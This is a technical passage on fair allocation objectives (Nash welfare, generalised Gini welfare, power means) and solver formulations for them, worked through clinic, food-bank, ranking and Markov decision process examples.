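| Objective | Food for each site | Demand filled |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | 2, 2, 2 | 100%, 50%, 17% |
| Gini weights (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) | 2, 4, 0 | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| Maximin | 0.67, 1.33, 4 | 33%, 33%, 33% |

Under Nash welfare, no site would prefer another's delivery to its own. Under Gini weights, the largest site envies both of the others. Under maximin, the smallest site envies the largest, whose 4 units would more than cover the smallest site's needs.

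The Nash allocation still looks unfair if the largest site needs more food because it feeds six times as many people as the smallest. Sinclair and colleagues allow for this by raising each site's utility to a power that reflects its size. With sizes of 2, 4 and 12, maximising weighted Nash welfare fills a third of demand at every site, as maximin does. The planner must therefore decide whether the recipients are sites or people before judging whether a split is equal.

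Perfect envy-freeness may be impossible with indivisible items, since one item cannot go to two people. A weaker standard requires that, for a fixed number k, removing at most k items from another person's share would end any envy of that share. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* that, among continuous welfare functions that rise with every recipient's utility, only those that choose the same allocations as Nash welfare always meet this standard. This holds for every k, even when all the items are identical.

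Positive rank weights cannot guarantee envy-freeness up to k visits for any fixed k. If the clinic has 100 visits to allocate, Gini weights give all of them to A, and B's envy ends only if all 100 are removed from A's allocation. If the staff record A's yield as 2, the split is about 33 to 67, and A envies B. With enough visits, the number that must be removed to end the envy exceeds any fixed k. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) shows a related result for divisible resources, that only Nash welfare is always proportional among rules that maximise a sum of transformed utilities.

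These theorems matter only if envy is a good test of fairness for the problem. When the visits are identical and both districts want more of them, envy-freeness requires giving each district the same number. A planner who thinks B should have more visits because its patients are harder to treat must accept that A will envy B. Moulin notes that the no-envy test compares the resources people receive, whereas a welfare function uses only the resulting utilities.

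### Nash welfare when demands arrive one at a time

The link between Nash welfare and envy-freeness weakens when the planner does not know future demands. Suppose a driver has 2 units of food for two sites, each of which may need 0.5 or 1.5, and the first site needs 1.5. If the second also needs 1.5, the only efficient and envy-free split is 1 each, but if it needs 0.5, the only such split is 1.5 and 0.5. The driver must decide how much to leave at the first site before learning what the second needs. Sinclair and colleagues use examples like this to prove that no sequential rule can always be both efficient and envy-free. They aim instead to stay close to the allocation that would have been fair in hindsight.

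In *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework*, Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues (2023) maximise the expected sum of the logarithms of utilities. When nothing is uncertain, this is equivalent to maximising the product of utilities. Recipients may return several times, so the state includes past demands and allocations. Solving the whole problem quickly becomes impractical, so their algorithm, SAFFE, treats expected future demands as if they were certain.

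Suppose there are 10 units of food to share. Site A asks for 6 today and will ask for 2 tomorrow, while site B asks for nothing today but should need about 6 tomorrow. SAFFE first plans a total for each site by raising both totals together until the food runs out or a site's demand is met. Here each planned total is 5. Three quarters of A's demand falls today, so A gets three quarters of its total now, or 3.75 units, and the rest stays in reserve.

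This method tends to hold back too much for demand that may never appear. An improved version, SAFFE-D, reduces uncertain future demands by a multiple of their standard deviation. If B's demand has a standard deviation of 2 and the multiple is 1, the planner assumes B will demand only 4 units. A's planned total rises to 6, of which it gets 4.5 today.

Taking logarithms before averaging changes the objective. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving someone with nothing gives a policy a score of minus infinity. To avoid this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm, which has the same effect as adding that amount to everyone's benefit. In the clinic, adding 0.01 moves A's share only from 50% to 50.4%. If the staff recorded all benefits in a unit a thousand times as large, the same 0.01 would equal 10 in the original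 units, and A would get every visit.

The expected sum of logarithms also does not depend on whether people's outcomes are correlated. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 1 each or 4 each, while another decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 4. Both tosses have the same expected sum of logarithms, although only the second creates inequality. Expected Gini welfare is 2.5 for the first and 1.75 for the second. A planner who cares about inequality in the actual outcomes should therefore not use the logarithmic form just because it is easier to optimise.

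### Generalised means

Nash welfare is one of the power means, the family mentioned earlier in connection with learning a policy maker's welfare function. They are also called generalised means:

Mq(u) = ((u1^q + ... + un^q) / n)^(1/q)

The number q sets how much priority the worse off get. When q = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As q approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks allocations as Nash welfare does. As q falls towards minus infinity, it approaches maximin. In the clinic, the best share for A changes smoothly with q.

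| q | A's share of visits | Utilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 100% | (4, 0) |
| 1/2 | 80% | (3.2, 0.2) |
| 0 (Nash) | 50% | (2, 0.5) |
| −1 | 33% | (1.33, 0.67) |
| towards minus infinity (maximin) | 20% | (0.8, 0.8) |

With rank weights, the allocation would jump from the first row to the last. A planner can choose q to get a compromise between the two, and any q below 1 gives both districts some visits. However, only Nash welfare gives shares that don't depend on the unit used to record each district's yield. If the staff recorded A's yield as 2, A's share would fall from 80% to 67% for q = 1/2 and rise from 33% to 41% for q = −1.

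Moulin derives this family from a few requirements. If a recipient has the same utility under two options, that utility must not affect the choice between them. Together with continuity and anonymity, this means the planner adds up some function of each utility. If the ranking must also stay the same when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number, the function has to be a power or a logarithm. The preference for Pigou–Dalton transfers rules out values of q above 1. Generalised Gini welfare fails the first requirement, which is why a third district could reverse a choice between two others.

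In return, the planner gets independence from a common shift in utilities. Pardeshi and colleagues also study Kolm welfare, a family of sums that has this property. One member is minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−u). It gives A 48% of the visits, and adding a constant to both utilities doesn't change that share. But if the staff doubled all the recorded benefits, A's share would fall to 34%. Generalised Gini welfare ranks allocations the same way after either kind of change. The Kolm and generalised-mean families share only their extremes, the utilitarian objective and maximin, so a planner who wants both kinds of independence and a compromise between those extremes can't use a sum that transforms each utility separately.

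Generalised means can also work well when items arrive one at a time. *Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) studies T items whose values to each recipient become known on arrival. Its greedy rule gives each item to the recipient for whom it raises welfare most. Under Nash welfare, if A has had three clinic visits and B two, another visit would add a third to A's total and a half to B's, so B gets it. When the values follow the same distribution throughout, the average regret compared with the best allocation in hindsight shrinks roughly as 1/T, even though the rule does not use the distribution. The result covers Nash welfare and every other q below 1, but not maximin.

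If the distribution changes over time and the planner has no data about it, no rule can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. Yang and colleagues show that records from a single earlier run are enough to restore the 1/T rate, provided that each period of that run followed the same distribution as the corresponding period now. The planner repeatedly solves for the best allocation as if the remaining items will be the ones in the records. If conditions have changed since the earlier run, regret grows with the size of the change. A food bank with one well-documented season could use this approach, although the theorem assumes that today's deliveries do not affect tomorrow's needs.

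### Matching the objective to the problem

Generalised Gini welfare suits planners who can justify measuring everyone's utility in a common unit, such as minutes of waiting or weeks of treatment completed. Utilities with the same name may still not be comparable. For example, one percentage point of demand filled is a few meals at a small food site and perhaps hundreds at a large one, so the planner must decide whether those points should count equally. Nash welfare is safer when recipients report private valuations on scales that nobody can check, as users of a shared computing cluster might.

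Nash welfare needs a zero that the planner can justify, such as what each recipient would have without the programme. The choice of zero matters under both objectives when starting levels differ. Suppose a call would increase the time one mother listens to health messages from 20 weeks to 22, and another mother's from 2 weeks to 4. Both objectives favour calling the second mother if utility is total weeks, but treat the two alike if utility is weeks gained from the call. Generalised Gini welfare is the better choice when utilities are negative and any maximum would be arbitrary, as with waiting times.

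A planner who cannot accept exclusion can keep generalised Gini welfare instead of switching to Nash welfare, and either raise w1 or guarantee a minimum share of visits. In the clinic, raising w1 until w1/w2 exceeds 4 gives B four visits in five and leaves A with one. A guaranteed minimum is less drastic. If B must get at least one visit in ten, Gini weights give A the other nine, for average utilities of 3.6 for A and 0.1 for B. The planner then has to justify the minimum, but people outside the programme can understand "one visit in ten" more easily than a ratio of rank weights.

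## Writing the objective in a form a solver can handle

With two districts and one unknown, a planner can find the best policy by hand. Larger problems need a solver, a program that searches for the best values of many unknowns. Solvers are fastest and most reliable on linear programs, in which the objective and the constraints are sums of the unknowns with fixed multipliers. Generalised Gini welfare doesn't have this form as it stands, because the multiplier on a recipient's utility depends on that recipient's rank, which depends on the allocation the solver is looking for.

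The planner could solve a separate problem for each possible order of the recipients, but ten recipients can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Yager suggested tracking the order with yes-or-no variables, which solvers can handle, though often slowly. Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003) showed in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective* that these variables are unnecessary when the weights fall with rank.

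### The lowest of many weighted sums

Since no other pairing of weights with recipients gives a lower sum, generalised Gini welfare is the minimum over all ways of assigning the n weights to the n recipients:

W(u) = min over assignments π of Σi wπ(i) × ui

Here π(i) is the rank whose weight goes to recipient i. With utilities (1, 4, 7) and Gini weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the six assignments give weighted sums of 24/9, 30/9, 30/9, 42/9, 42/9 and 48/9. The Gini welfare is the lowest of these, 24/9.

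For any fixed assignment of weights to recipients, the weighted sum is linear in the utilities. Welfare is the minimum of these sums, so it is concave and piecewise linear, with the linear pieces meeting where recipients tie. If every mixture of two possible allocations is also possible, a solver that keeps improving welfare will reach the best allocation rather than get stuck at a lower peak. If the weights rose with rank, welfare would instead be the maximum of these sums and could have many separate peaks.

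The formula gives a linear program that maximises a number z, where z is no larger than any of the weighted sums. This requires n! constraints, one for each assignment, but the solver can add them as needed. It solves the problem with a few of them, sorts the utilities in the answer, adds the constraint for that order and repeats until the answer satisfies every constraint.

In the three-district clinic example, where a visit yields 4 units in A, 1 in B and 2 in C, the solver needs only two of the six constraints. Suppose it starts with the Gini weights in the order B, C, A, from worst off to best off. The best plan then sends every visit to C, with z = 6/9. But C is now the best off, so the solver adds the constraint for the order B, A, C. The new plan gives A a third of the visits and C two thirds, with z = 0.59. This equals the plan's true welfare, so the solver can stop.

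Ogryczak and Śliwiński tested an equivalent method on investment portfolios, with equally likely scenarios in place of recipients and returns in place of utilities. With 300 scenarios and 20 assets, it took about 17 seconds on a 200 MHz computer. It was less reliable with more assets, and 8 of the 20 test problems with 200 scenarios and 60 assets ran into numerical trouble or exceeded the 500-second limit.

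### A linear program built from running totals

A second method uses the formula behind the test for Lorenz dominance. For each k, it multiplies Uk, the total utility of the k worst-off recipients, by wk − wk+1, then adds up the results. For (1, 4, 7), the totals are 1, 5 and 12. The Gini weights give multipliers of 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, so welfare is (2 + 10 + 12)/9 = 24/9, as before.

A threshold t lets us compute each Uk without sorting. Uk is the highest value, over all t, of k times t minus the total amount by which recipients fall short of t. For k = 2 and utilities (1, 4, 7), a threshold of 3 gives 6 − 2 = 4, a threshold of 4 gives 8 − 3 = 5, and a threshold of 8 gives 16 − 12 = 4. The highest possible value is 5, which is U2. Raising t slightly adds k times the increase and subtracts the increase once for each recipient below t, so the result rises while fewer than k recipients are below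 t and falls once more than k are.

The solver can choose all the thresholds at the same time as the allocation. The complete program is

maximise Σk (wk − wk+1) × (k × tk − Σi dik)

subject to dik ≥ tk − ui and dik ≥ 0 for every i and k

where wn+1 = 0. The threshold tk may take any value, and the slack variable dik is recipient i's shortfall below it. Further constraints describe how the allocation determines the utilities. Because the weights never rise with rank, no multiplier wk − wk+1 is negative, so maximising the whole expression pushes each bracket with a positive multiplier up to its true value, Uk. With a negative multiplier, the solver would push the bracket down without limit.

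The program is linear if the utilities are linear in the planner's decisions. This is true of the clinic's shares of visits and, with a suitable choice of variables, of expected totals in a Markov decision process. If each extra visit to a district does less good than the last, the program is convex but not linear, and solvers can still handle it.

For burdens, the planner minimises the weighted sum and uses the corresponding formula for the sum of the k largest values. Ogryczak and Tamir (2003) also write this formula with one threshold and n slack variables. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use this version to describe the best lottery over battery controllers when the average wear on each cell is known.

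With n recipients, the program adds n thresholds and n² slack variables. The food bank with seventy sites would need 4,970 extra variables, which is manageable, but 15,000 recipients would need about 225 million. If two neighbouring weights are equal, their multiplier is zero and the planner can leave out that threshold. For example, a planner with 100 recipients might give one weight to the 25 worst off and a lower weight to everyone else. The objective then depends only on U25 and the overall total, so it needs just one threshold and 100 slack variables.

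Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, suggests using only some of the running totals even when all the weights differ. This reduces the number of variables but can leave avoidable inequality between the chosen ranks. With only U1 and U3, for example, (1, 4, 7) and (1, 5.5, 5.5) score the same.

Running totals can also be used to compute leximin exactly. The solver first maximises U1, then maximises U2 while keeping U1 at its maximum, and so on up to Un. This avoids the numerical problems that very unequal weights can cause.

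### A smaller program

Chassein and Goerigk, in *Alternative Formulations for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Objective*, reduce the number of extra variables from n² + n to 2n. They use one variable λi for each rank and one variable νj for each recipient:

maximise Σi λi + Σj νj, subject to λi + νj ≤ wi × uj for every i and j

Any assignment uses each rank and each recipient exactly once, so adding up its n constraints shows that the objective cannot exceed that assignment's weighted sum. The objective is therefore at most the lowest of these sums, which is generalised Gini welfare. By linear programming duality, some choice of variables reaches this bound. For (1, 4, 7) and Gini weights, λ = (5/9, 3/9, −5/9) and ν = (0, 9/9, 12/9) reach it, with a total of 24/9.

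| Formulation | Extra variables | Extra constraints | Variables and constraints for 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assignments | 1 | n! | 1 and about 10^158 |
| Running totals | n² + n | n², plus dik ≥ 0 | 10,100 and 10,000 |
| Chassein and Goerigk | 2n | n² | 200 and 10,000 |

On portfolio problems with 100 scenarios and 100 assets, Chassein and Goerigk's program cut the average solution time from 10.55 seconds to 1.14 seconds with one standard algorithm, and from 3.20 seconds to 0.73 seconds with another. These savings matter more when a problem contains yes-or-no decisions, because the solver then has to solve many linear programs during its search.

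Tsang and Shehadeh use the same device to choose where to open facilities so that both total transport cost and the gaps between customers' costs stay low. Their program is smaller than the usual formulation, which has a variable for the gap between every pair of customers. With 50 locations and the strongest emphasis on fairness, the smaller program took 10 to 28 minutes on average, depending on the number of facilities, while the usual formulation often failed to finish within two hours. When total cost was given more weight, the two took about the same time.

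### Capping the Gini index

A planner can also maximise total utility subject to an upper limit g on the Gini index. Multiplying out the formula for the index gives

Σi Σj |ui − uj| ≤ 2ng × Σi ui

The left side is convex and the right side is linear, so if two lists of utilities meet the limit, any mixture of them does too. The constraint holds exactly when Gini welfare is at least (1 − g) times the mean, so the planner can also write it with Chassein and Goerigk's 2n variables.

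In the two-district clinic, capping the Gini index produces the compromises that rank weights do not. District A gets 37% of the visits with a cap of 0.2, 50% with a cap of 0.3 and 69% with a cap of 0.4. With the 0.3 cap, the best policy is to alternate between the districts.

A cap is most useful when a funder or regulator has already set a limit on inequality, or when a board wants to know how much limiting inequality reduces the total. For example, raising the clinic's cap from 0.30 to 0.31 would increase the total by about 0.05 units a week. Board members may find a figure like this easier to discuss than a ratio of weights.

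A cap on the Gini index can also cause waste. Suppose A could gain 10 units from a resource that B cannot use, while B can gain at most 1. A cap of 0.25 would hold A to 3 units and waste the other 7, although B would lose nothing if A used them. In Ogryczak's example, two recipients get either (0, 0) or (2, 8). The second plan has a Gini index of 0.3, so a cap of 0.25 would leave only (0, 0). Ogryczak shows that treating the mean and inequality as two separate goals does not rule out (0, 0) either. The remedy is to replace the inequality measure with the mean minus that measure, as Gini welfare does, because no positive combination of the mean and Gini welfare favours (0, 0).

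A weighted objective is therefore safer when some benefits cannot move between recipients. It also remains convex when extra units bring diminishing benefits, whereas a Gini cap may not. Unlike the Gini index, it works with negative utilities.

*Planning Online Advertising Using Gini Indices* (Lejeune and Turner, 2015) puts equality in the objective and efficiency in the constraints. Advertisers want a website to show their adverts evenly across the audience segments they target, but different advertisers compete for the same viewers. The planner maximises evenness, as measured by the Gini index, while limiting how far deliveries fall short of demand. Without that limit, the planner could achieve perfect equality by delivering very little. Managers can use Lorenz curves to monitor how evenly the website delivers each advert.

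### Improving a policy in small steps

When the linear program is too large, the planner can start with any policy and improve it step by step. This requires the gradient, which is the list of rates at which welfare rises with each utility. As long as the ranks do not change, each recipient's entry in the gradient is the weight for their current rank. For utilities (1, 4, 7) and Gini weights, the gradient is (5/9, 3/9, 1/9). To judge a small change in policy, the planner multiplies its effect on each recipient's utility by that recipient's weight and adds up the results.

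At a tie, the weights can be assigned by rank in more than one way. Each assignment gives a supergradient, a list of slopes whose linear approximation never underestimates welfare. This follows from the minimum formula, because each of these assignments gives the exact welfare at the current point and at least the true welfare everywhere else.

However, the slopes jump when recipients swap ranks, so a solver that moves by a fixed multiple of the slope may never settle. Suppose the clinic's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, for which equality is best, at p = 0.2. Welfare falls by 0.5 per unit increase in p above 0.2 and rises by 3.5 per unit below it. If each step is a tenth of the slope and p starts at 0.52, p falls by 0.05 at a time to 0.17, then jumps back to 0.52 and repeats the cycle forever. Shrinking the steps over time solves the problem, but progress is slow.

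### Smoothing the weights in a ranking system

*Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) applies gradient methods to recommender systems, which show each user a ranked list of items such as songs or films. Both users and items count as recipients. A user's utility depends on how much they value the items they see, especially those near the top. An item's utility is the attention it receives from all users. The objective is a weighted average of generalised Gini welfare for users and for items. The policy needs a probability for every combination of user, item and position, so with 15,000 users and 15,000 items, the linear program would have more than three trillion variables.

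Do and Usunier build on the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step, the method finds the policy that would be best if the current slopes stayed fixed, then moves part of the way towards it. Step t covers 2/(t + 2) of the distance. In a ranking system, finding that policy only requires scoring the items for each user and putting the highest scores first. The final policy is a lottery over the rankings found along the way, so the system can use it directly.

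Jumping slopes can make this method stall before it reaches the best policy. Do and Usunier therefore replace welfare with a smoothed version:

Wβ(u) = max over v of [W(v) − Σi (ui − vi)² / (2β)]

The smoothed welfare of u is the largest value, over all lists v, of the welfare of v minus a penalty for its distance from u. It exceeds true welfare by at most β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. A larger β makes the slopes change more gradually but the approximation less accurate.

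The slopes of Wβ are blends of the original weights. With two recipients, original weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and β = 1, each recipient has a weight of 1/2 when they are tied. If one is behind by 0.2, that recipient's weight is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the weights are the original 3/4 and 1/4.

With more recipients, the blended weights are the point closest to −u/β among all mixtures of the possible assignments. Computing this point reduces to isotonic regression, which finds the closest list of numbers to a given one that keeps a required order. The algorithm sorts the recipients by utility and pools neighbours whose gap in utility is smaller than β times the difference between their weights. It then compares neighbouring pools in the same way, using their average utilities and weights. Once pooling is complete, each member i gets the pool's average weight plus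 (ū − uᵢ)/β, where uᵢ is the member's utility and ū is the pool's average utility.

For utilities (1, 1.2, 4), Gini weights and β = 1, the algorithm pools the first two recipients. Their weights change from 0.556 and 0.333 to 0.544 and 0.344, while the third recipient's weight stays at 0.111. The computation takes little longer than sorting the list.

Do and Usunier reduce β in proportion to 1/√t, so the smoothed objective approaches the true one. Their bound on the welfare lost after T steps shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. If the objective were smooth from the start, halving the bound would take only twice as many.

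They tested the method on music data from Last.fm, with about 2,000 users and 2,500 artists, and on film ratings from MovieLens, with 15,000 users and 15,000 films. For a given level of inequality between items, it achieved higher total user utility than a method that used the standard deviation instead of the Gini index. With suitable weights, it also did better for the worst-off quarter and half of users than a method that adds up transformed utilities. In a third test, where the task was to recommend 13,000 Twitter users to one another, it again gave the best compromises.

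These results partly reflect the design of the tests, which measured exactly what the new method maximised, while its competitors maximised substitutes. Do and Usunier also treated estimated preferences as the users' true preferences. The tests are better evidence that the optimisation works at this scale. Without smoothing, the Frank–Wolfe method stalled below the best value on Last.fm. On MovieLens it reached the best value, but more slowly than with well-chosen smoothing. The new method also needed more computation, taking 5,000 steps on Last.fm and 50,000 on MovieLens, compared with 1,000 and 5,000 for the smooth competing objectives.

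### Indivisible goods

All these methods require allocations that can be mixed. Lotteries make this possible for expected utilities, but a planner who cares about actual outcomes cannot divide an item such as a car. A linear program that ignores this gives only an upper bound on welfare, and finding the best whole-number allocation can take a very long time. Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2019) point out in *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* that minimising the Gini index is also intractable in general.

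In one example, three people hire three cars. The first allocation gives each person a car worth 8 to them, and the second gives each a car worth 1, so both have a Gini index of 0. The third gives them cars worth 3, 7 and 18, the highest total. Gini welfare is 8 for the first allocation, 1 for the second and 6 for the third, so maximising it selects the first.

To avoid a long search, Aleksandrov and colleagues use greedy rules that allocate one item at a time. One rule picks, from the people who value an item, the recipient who would make the Gini index lowest. Suppose Ann values two items at 1 and 0.01, while Bob values them at 0.01 and 1. The index is 1/2 whoever gets the first item, so the rule picks at random. If it picks Bob, it then gives Ann the second item to make them equal, and each ends up with 0.01 when both could have had 1. If it picks Ann, it finds the best allocation, so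 on average it achieves just over half of the best total. Aleksandrov and colleagues conclude from a similar example that the loss has no upper limit, but this is true only when Bob gets the first item. A greedy rule that maximised Gini welfare would give Ann the first item and avoid the loss.

Simulations with five people and up to 100 items showed a similar weakness. With 100 items, minimising the Gini index made it nearly 50% lower than minimising envy (the extra value people saw in others' shares) did. But the envy rule achieved about 70% of the best possible total value, twice as much as the Gini rule. It also gave the worst-off person nearly 95% of the best possible minimum, compared with about 52% under the Gini rule. The values were random numbers, so the percentages may not carry over to real goods, but the Gini rule would still tend to give items to people who value them little.

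A food bank can divide its food among agencies but must choose whole delivery routes. *The Humanitarian Pickup and Distribution Problem* models a food bank that collects donations every day and delivers them to welfare agencies, with limited vehicle capacity and travelling time. Suppose one route collects 12 crates but has time for only two of three agencies, while another skips a supplier, collects 9 crates and reaches all three. The fairest deliveries are (0, 6, 6) on the first route and (3, 3, 3) on the second. Gini welfare is about 2.7 for the first and 3 for the second, so a planner maximising it would choose the second route, giving up a quarter of the food to reach the third agency.

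For a fixed route, dividing the load is a linear program, but the number of possible routes grows very quickly with the number of stops. In *A segment-based formulation and a matheuristic for the humanitarian pickup and distribution problem*, Eisenhandler and Tzur therefore use a matheuristic, which combines mathematical programming with a search that does not examine every possibility. In *The Multi-Period Humanitarian Gleaning and Distribution Problem* (2019), they study a food bank that must also decide when to collect unharvested crops from each farm, and so must plan collections and deliveries together over several periods.

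## Planning when today's allocation changes tomorrow's needs

In the clinic example so far, every visit to district A has yielded 4 units and every visit to B has yielded 1. Suppose instead that patients build up while A waits, so a second visit in a row to A yields only 3 units. Visiting A every week now gives average utilities of (3, 0), and alternating gives (2, 0.5). A utilitarian still sends every visit to A, because the total is 3 rather than 2.5. But with weights of 3/4 on the worse-off district and 1/4 on the other, visiting A every week scores 0.75 and alternating scores 0.875, the highest score of any policy. When the yields were fixed, no rank weights made alternation the single best policy.

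Scheduling this clinic is a small Markov decision process with one reward per recipient. The state is the district the clinic visited last week, and the action is the district it visits this week.

### Counting how often each choice occurs

The planner can describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often each combination of state and action occurs. The clinic has four such frequencies. For example, x(B, A) is the share of weeks in which the clinic visits A after visiting B the week before. A's average utility is 4 × x(B, A) + 3 × x(A, A), and B's is x(A, B) + x(B, B). Both are linear in the frequencies, even though the effect of a visit to A depends on where the clinic went the week before.

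The occupancies must add up to 1, and the clinic must switch from A to B as often as it switches back, so x(A, B) = x(B, A). Under alternation, x(A, B) and x(B, A) are both 1/2 and the other two occupancies are 0.

Most planning methods use discounted totals, in which a reward t rounds from now counts for γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The occupancy x(s, a) is then the expected discounted number of times that the planner takes action a in state s. If ri(s, a) is recipient i's reward, their expected total is

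Vi = Σs Σa ri(s, a) × x(s, a)

The occupancies must satisfy one balance equation for each state s:

Σa x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ × Σs′ Σa′ p(s | s′, a′) × x(s′, a′)

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side adds the probability of starting in s, μ(s), to the discounted number of arrivals from all states s′, where p(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s. Every non-negative solution corresponds to a policy, as Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) explain in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*. In state s, that policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the occupancies for s.

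The expected totals can now replace the utilities in Chassein and Goerigk's compact program. Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, write the result as

maximise Σi λi + Σj νj

subject to λi + νj ≤ wi × Vj for every i and j

together with the balance equations and x(s, a) ≥ 0. A single linear program therefore finds the policy with the highest welfare of expected totals. It cannot maximise expected welfare in the same way, because the occupancies do not show how often a high total for one recipient coincides with a low total for another. For that objective, the planner has to add the running totals to the state.

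### When the best policy needs a lottery

Occupancies also explain why a planner who cares about expected totals needs no memory, a result of Siddique and colleagues mentioned earlier. Even if a policy uses the whole history to choose each action, its occupancies satisfy the balance equations, because every visit to a state is either a start or an arrival. The policy constructed from those occupancies uses only the current state, but it gives each recipient the same expected total as the original policy.

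That policy may have to randomise. The possible occupancies form a many-sided shape, and Perny and colleagues note that its corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A linear objective always has a best point at a corner, so a planner who maximises the total never needs to randomise. The slope of generalised Gini welfare changes where recipients tie, so its best point can be a tie that lies between two corners. If one unit a week goes to Ann or Bob, the two corners are always giving it to Ann and always giving it to Bob, and a coin toss each week lies halfway between them.

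With n recipients, some optimal policy randomises in at most n − 1 states. This is because welfare is linear as long as the recipients' ranking stays the same, and that ranking has n − 1 places where neighbours can tie. With two recipients, randomising in one state is enough, even if the process has thousands of states.

Ruling out lotteries makes the problem much harder, because the linear program then needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action. In one of Perny and colleagues' examples, ten successive choices between two actions produce 1,024 different divisions of 1,023 units between two recipients, all of them Pareto-optimal. All but (511, 512) and (512, 511) are Lorenz-dominated, and an even lottery between those two gives each recipient an expected 511.5. In another example, the number of Lorenz-undominated divisions still doubles with each extra choice, so Perny and colleagues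 compute a smaller set that approximates all of them to within a chosen percentage.

### Where the process starts

With discounted totals, the best policy can also depend on the starting state. Siddique and colleagues show this with a three-state process adapted from Ogryczak, Perny and Weng's *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*. A similar process can be built from the clinic example. In the first state, the road to B is flooded and the clinic must visit A. In the second, the road is open and the clinic can visit either district. In the third, the season is over and nobody gets anything. The first two states last a week each, and the third is permanent. A visit is worth 1 unit to either district, the discount factor is 0.9 and the weights are again 3/4 and 1/4.

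| Choice when the road is open | Welfare if the season starts with the road open | Welfare if the season starts with the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Visit B | 0.25 | 0.925 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If the season starts with the road open, the coin toss is best because it gives each district an expected 0.5. If it starts with the flood, A has already had a visit, so the planner should send the next one to B, which brings the totals to (1, 0.9).

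Ordinary dynamic programming would get the second case wrong. It works backwards, finding the best choice in each later state and then using it to plan for earlier states. In the open-road state it would select the coin toss, and a season that starts with the flood would score 0.7 instead of 0.925.

The method works for a sum because earlier rewards add the same amount to every later option, without changing which is best. With rank weights, A's earlier visit changes who is worse off, so it can change which later option is best. *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) makes the same point about a version of the objective that also allows for unequal entitlements. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) adds that whether a single action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy.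 In the clinic example, whether visiting A on an open road is a mistake depends on what else the clinic will do.

Dynamic programming is still useful within the Frank–Wolfe method, which must find the best policy for fixed slopes at each step. If each named recipient has a fixed weight, the weighted rewards add up to a single reward, so dynamic programming can find that policy without solving the full linear program.

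When the planner does not know the starting state, a plan that gives both districts the same expected result can be unequal once that state is known. Suppose the flood and the open road are equally likely at the start of the season. The program then sends 24% of open-road visits to A and 76% to B, so that each district expects 0.725. If the road turns out to be open from the start, A expects only 0.24 and B expects 0.76, because the plan compensates B for a flood that did not happen. A planner who wants a fair result from that point on should solve the problem again once the starting state is known.

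### Long-run averages

When the planner averages over an endless future instead of discounting, the occupancies become shares of time, as in the first example. They add up to 1, and the starting probabilities disappear from the balance equations. Siddique and colleagues assume that any state can be reached from any other under some policy, except for states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Under this assumption, the highest achievable long-run welfare is the same from every starting state. The flooded-road process meets this condition only trivially, because every policy ends in the third state and has a long-run average of zero.

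However, there may be no best stationary policy. Suppose a clinic gives 1 unit a week to the district where it is based, but treats nobody during the week it takes to move to the other district. If it has a 1% chance of moving each week, each district averages 0.495 units a week. Lowering that chance brings both averages as close to 0.5 as the planner likes, but they never reach it, because a clinic with no chance of moving gives everything to one district.

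Siddique and colleagues also bound the long-run loss from using a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards, and use this bound to justify training with discounting. The moving clinic shows that no such bound can be small for every process. If the clinic starts in A and the discount factor is 0.99, the best discounted policy leaves A with a probability of 1% each week and then stays in B for good. Each district's expected discounted total is 49.75. But in the long run B gets everything, and welfare is 0.25 instead of 0.495. A discount factor closer to 1 does not help, because the clinic still moves only once, after a longer wait on average. A planner who cares about long-run averages should therefore check a discounted policy on that measure before using it.

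### Many recipients and one budget

In a restless bandit, such as the model behind SAHELI's call lists, each recipient has their own process and only a shared budget connects them. A weakly coupled Markov decision process extends the restless bandit to several actions and several resources.

The linear program still applies, but its state must describe every recipient at once. If each of N recipients can be in any of S conditions, there are S^N joint states. Tu and colleagues consider identical machines that wear out, with a limit on how many the planner can replace per round. The table shows the size of the problem for machines with three stages of wear and one replacement per round.

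| Machines | Joint states | Variables in the linear program | States if the planner only counts machines at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 1,468 | 21 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 649,559 | 66 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10^47 | about 5 × 10^49 | 5,151 |

The last column is available only if the planner can treat machines at the same stage as interchangeable. A policy treats recipients interchangeably if swapping two recipients' conditions also swaps their chances of each action. Tu and colleagues prove that this requirement does not lower the maximum generalised Gini welfare if all recipients have the same process and rewards, each action uses the same resources whoever receives it, and the starting probabilities do not depend on the recipients' names. Among such policies, any that maximises the mean expected total also maximises generalised Gini welfare, for every set of rank weights.

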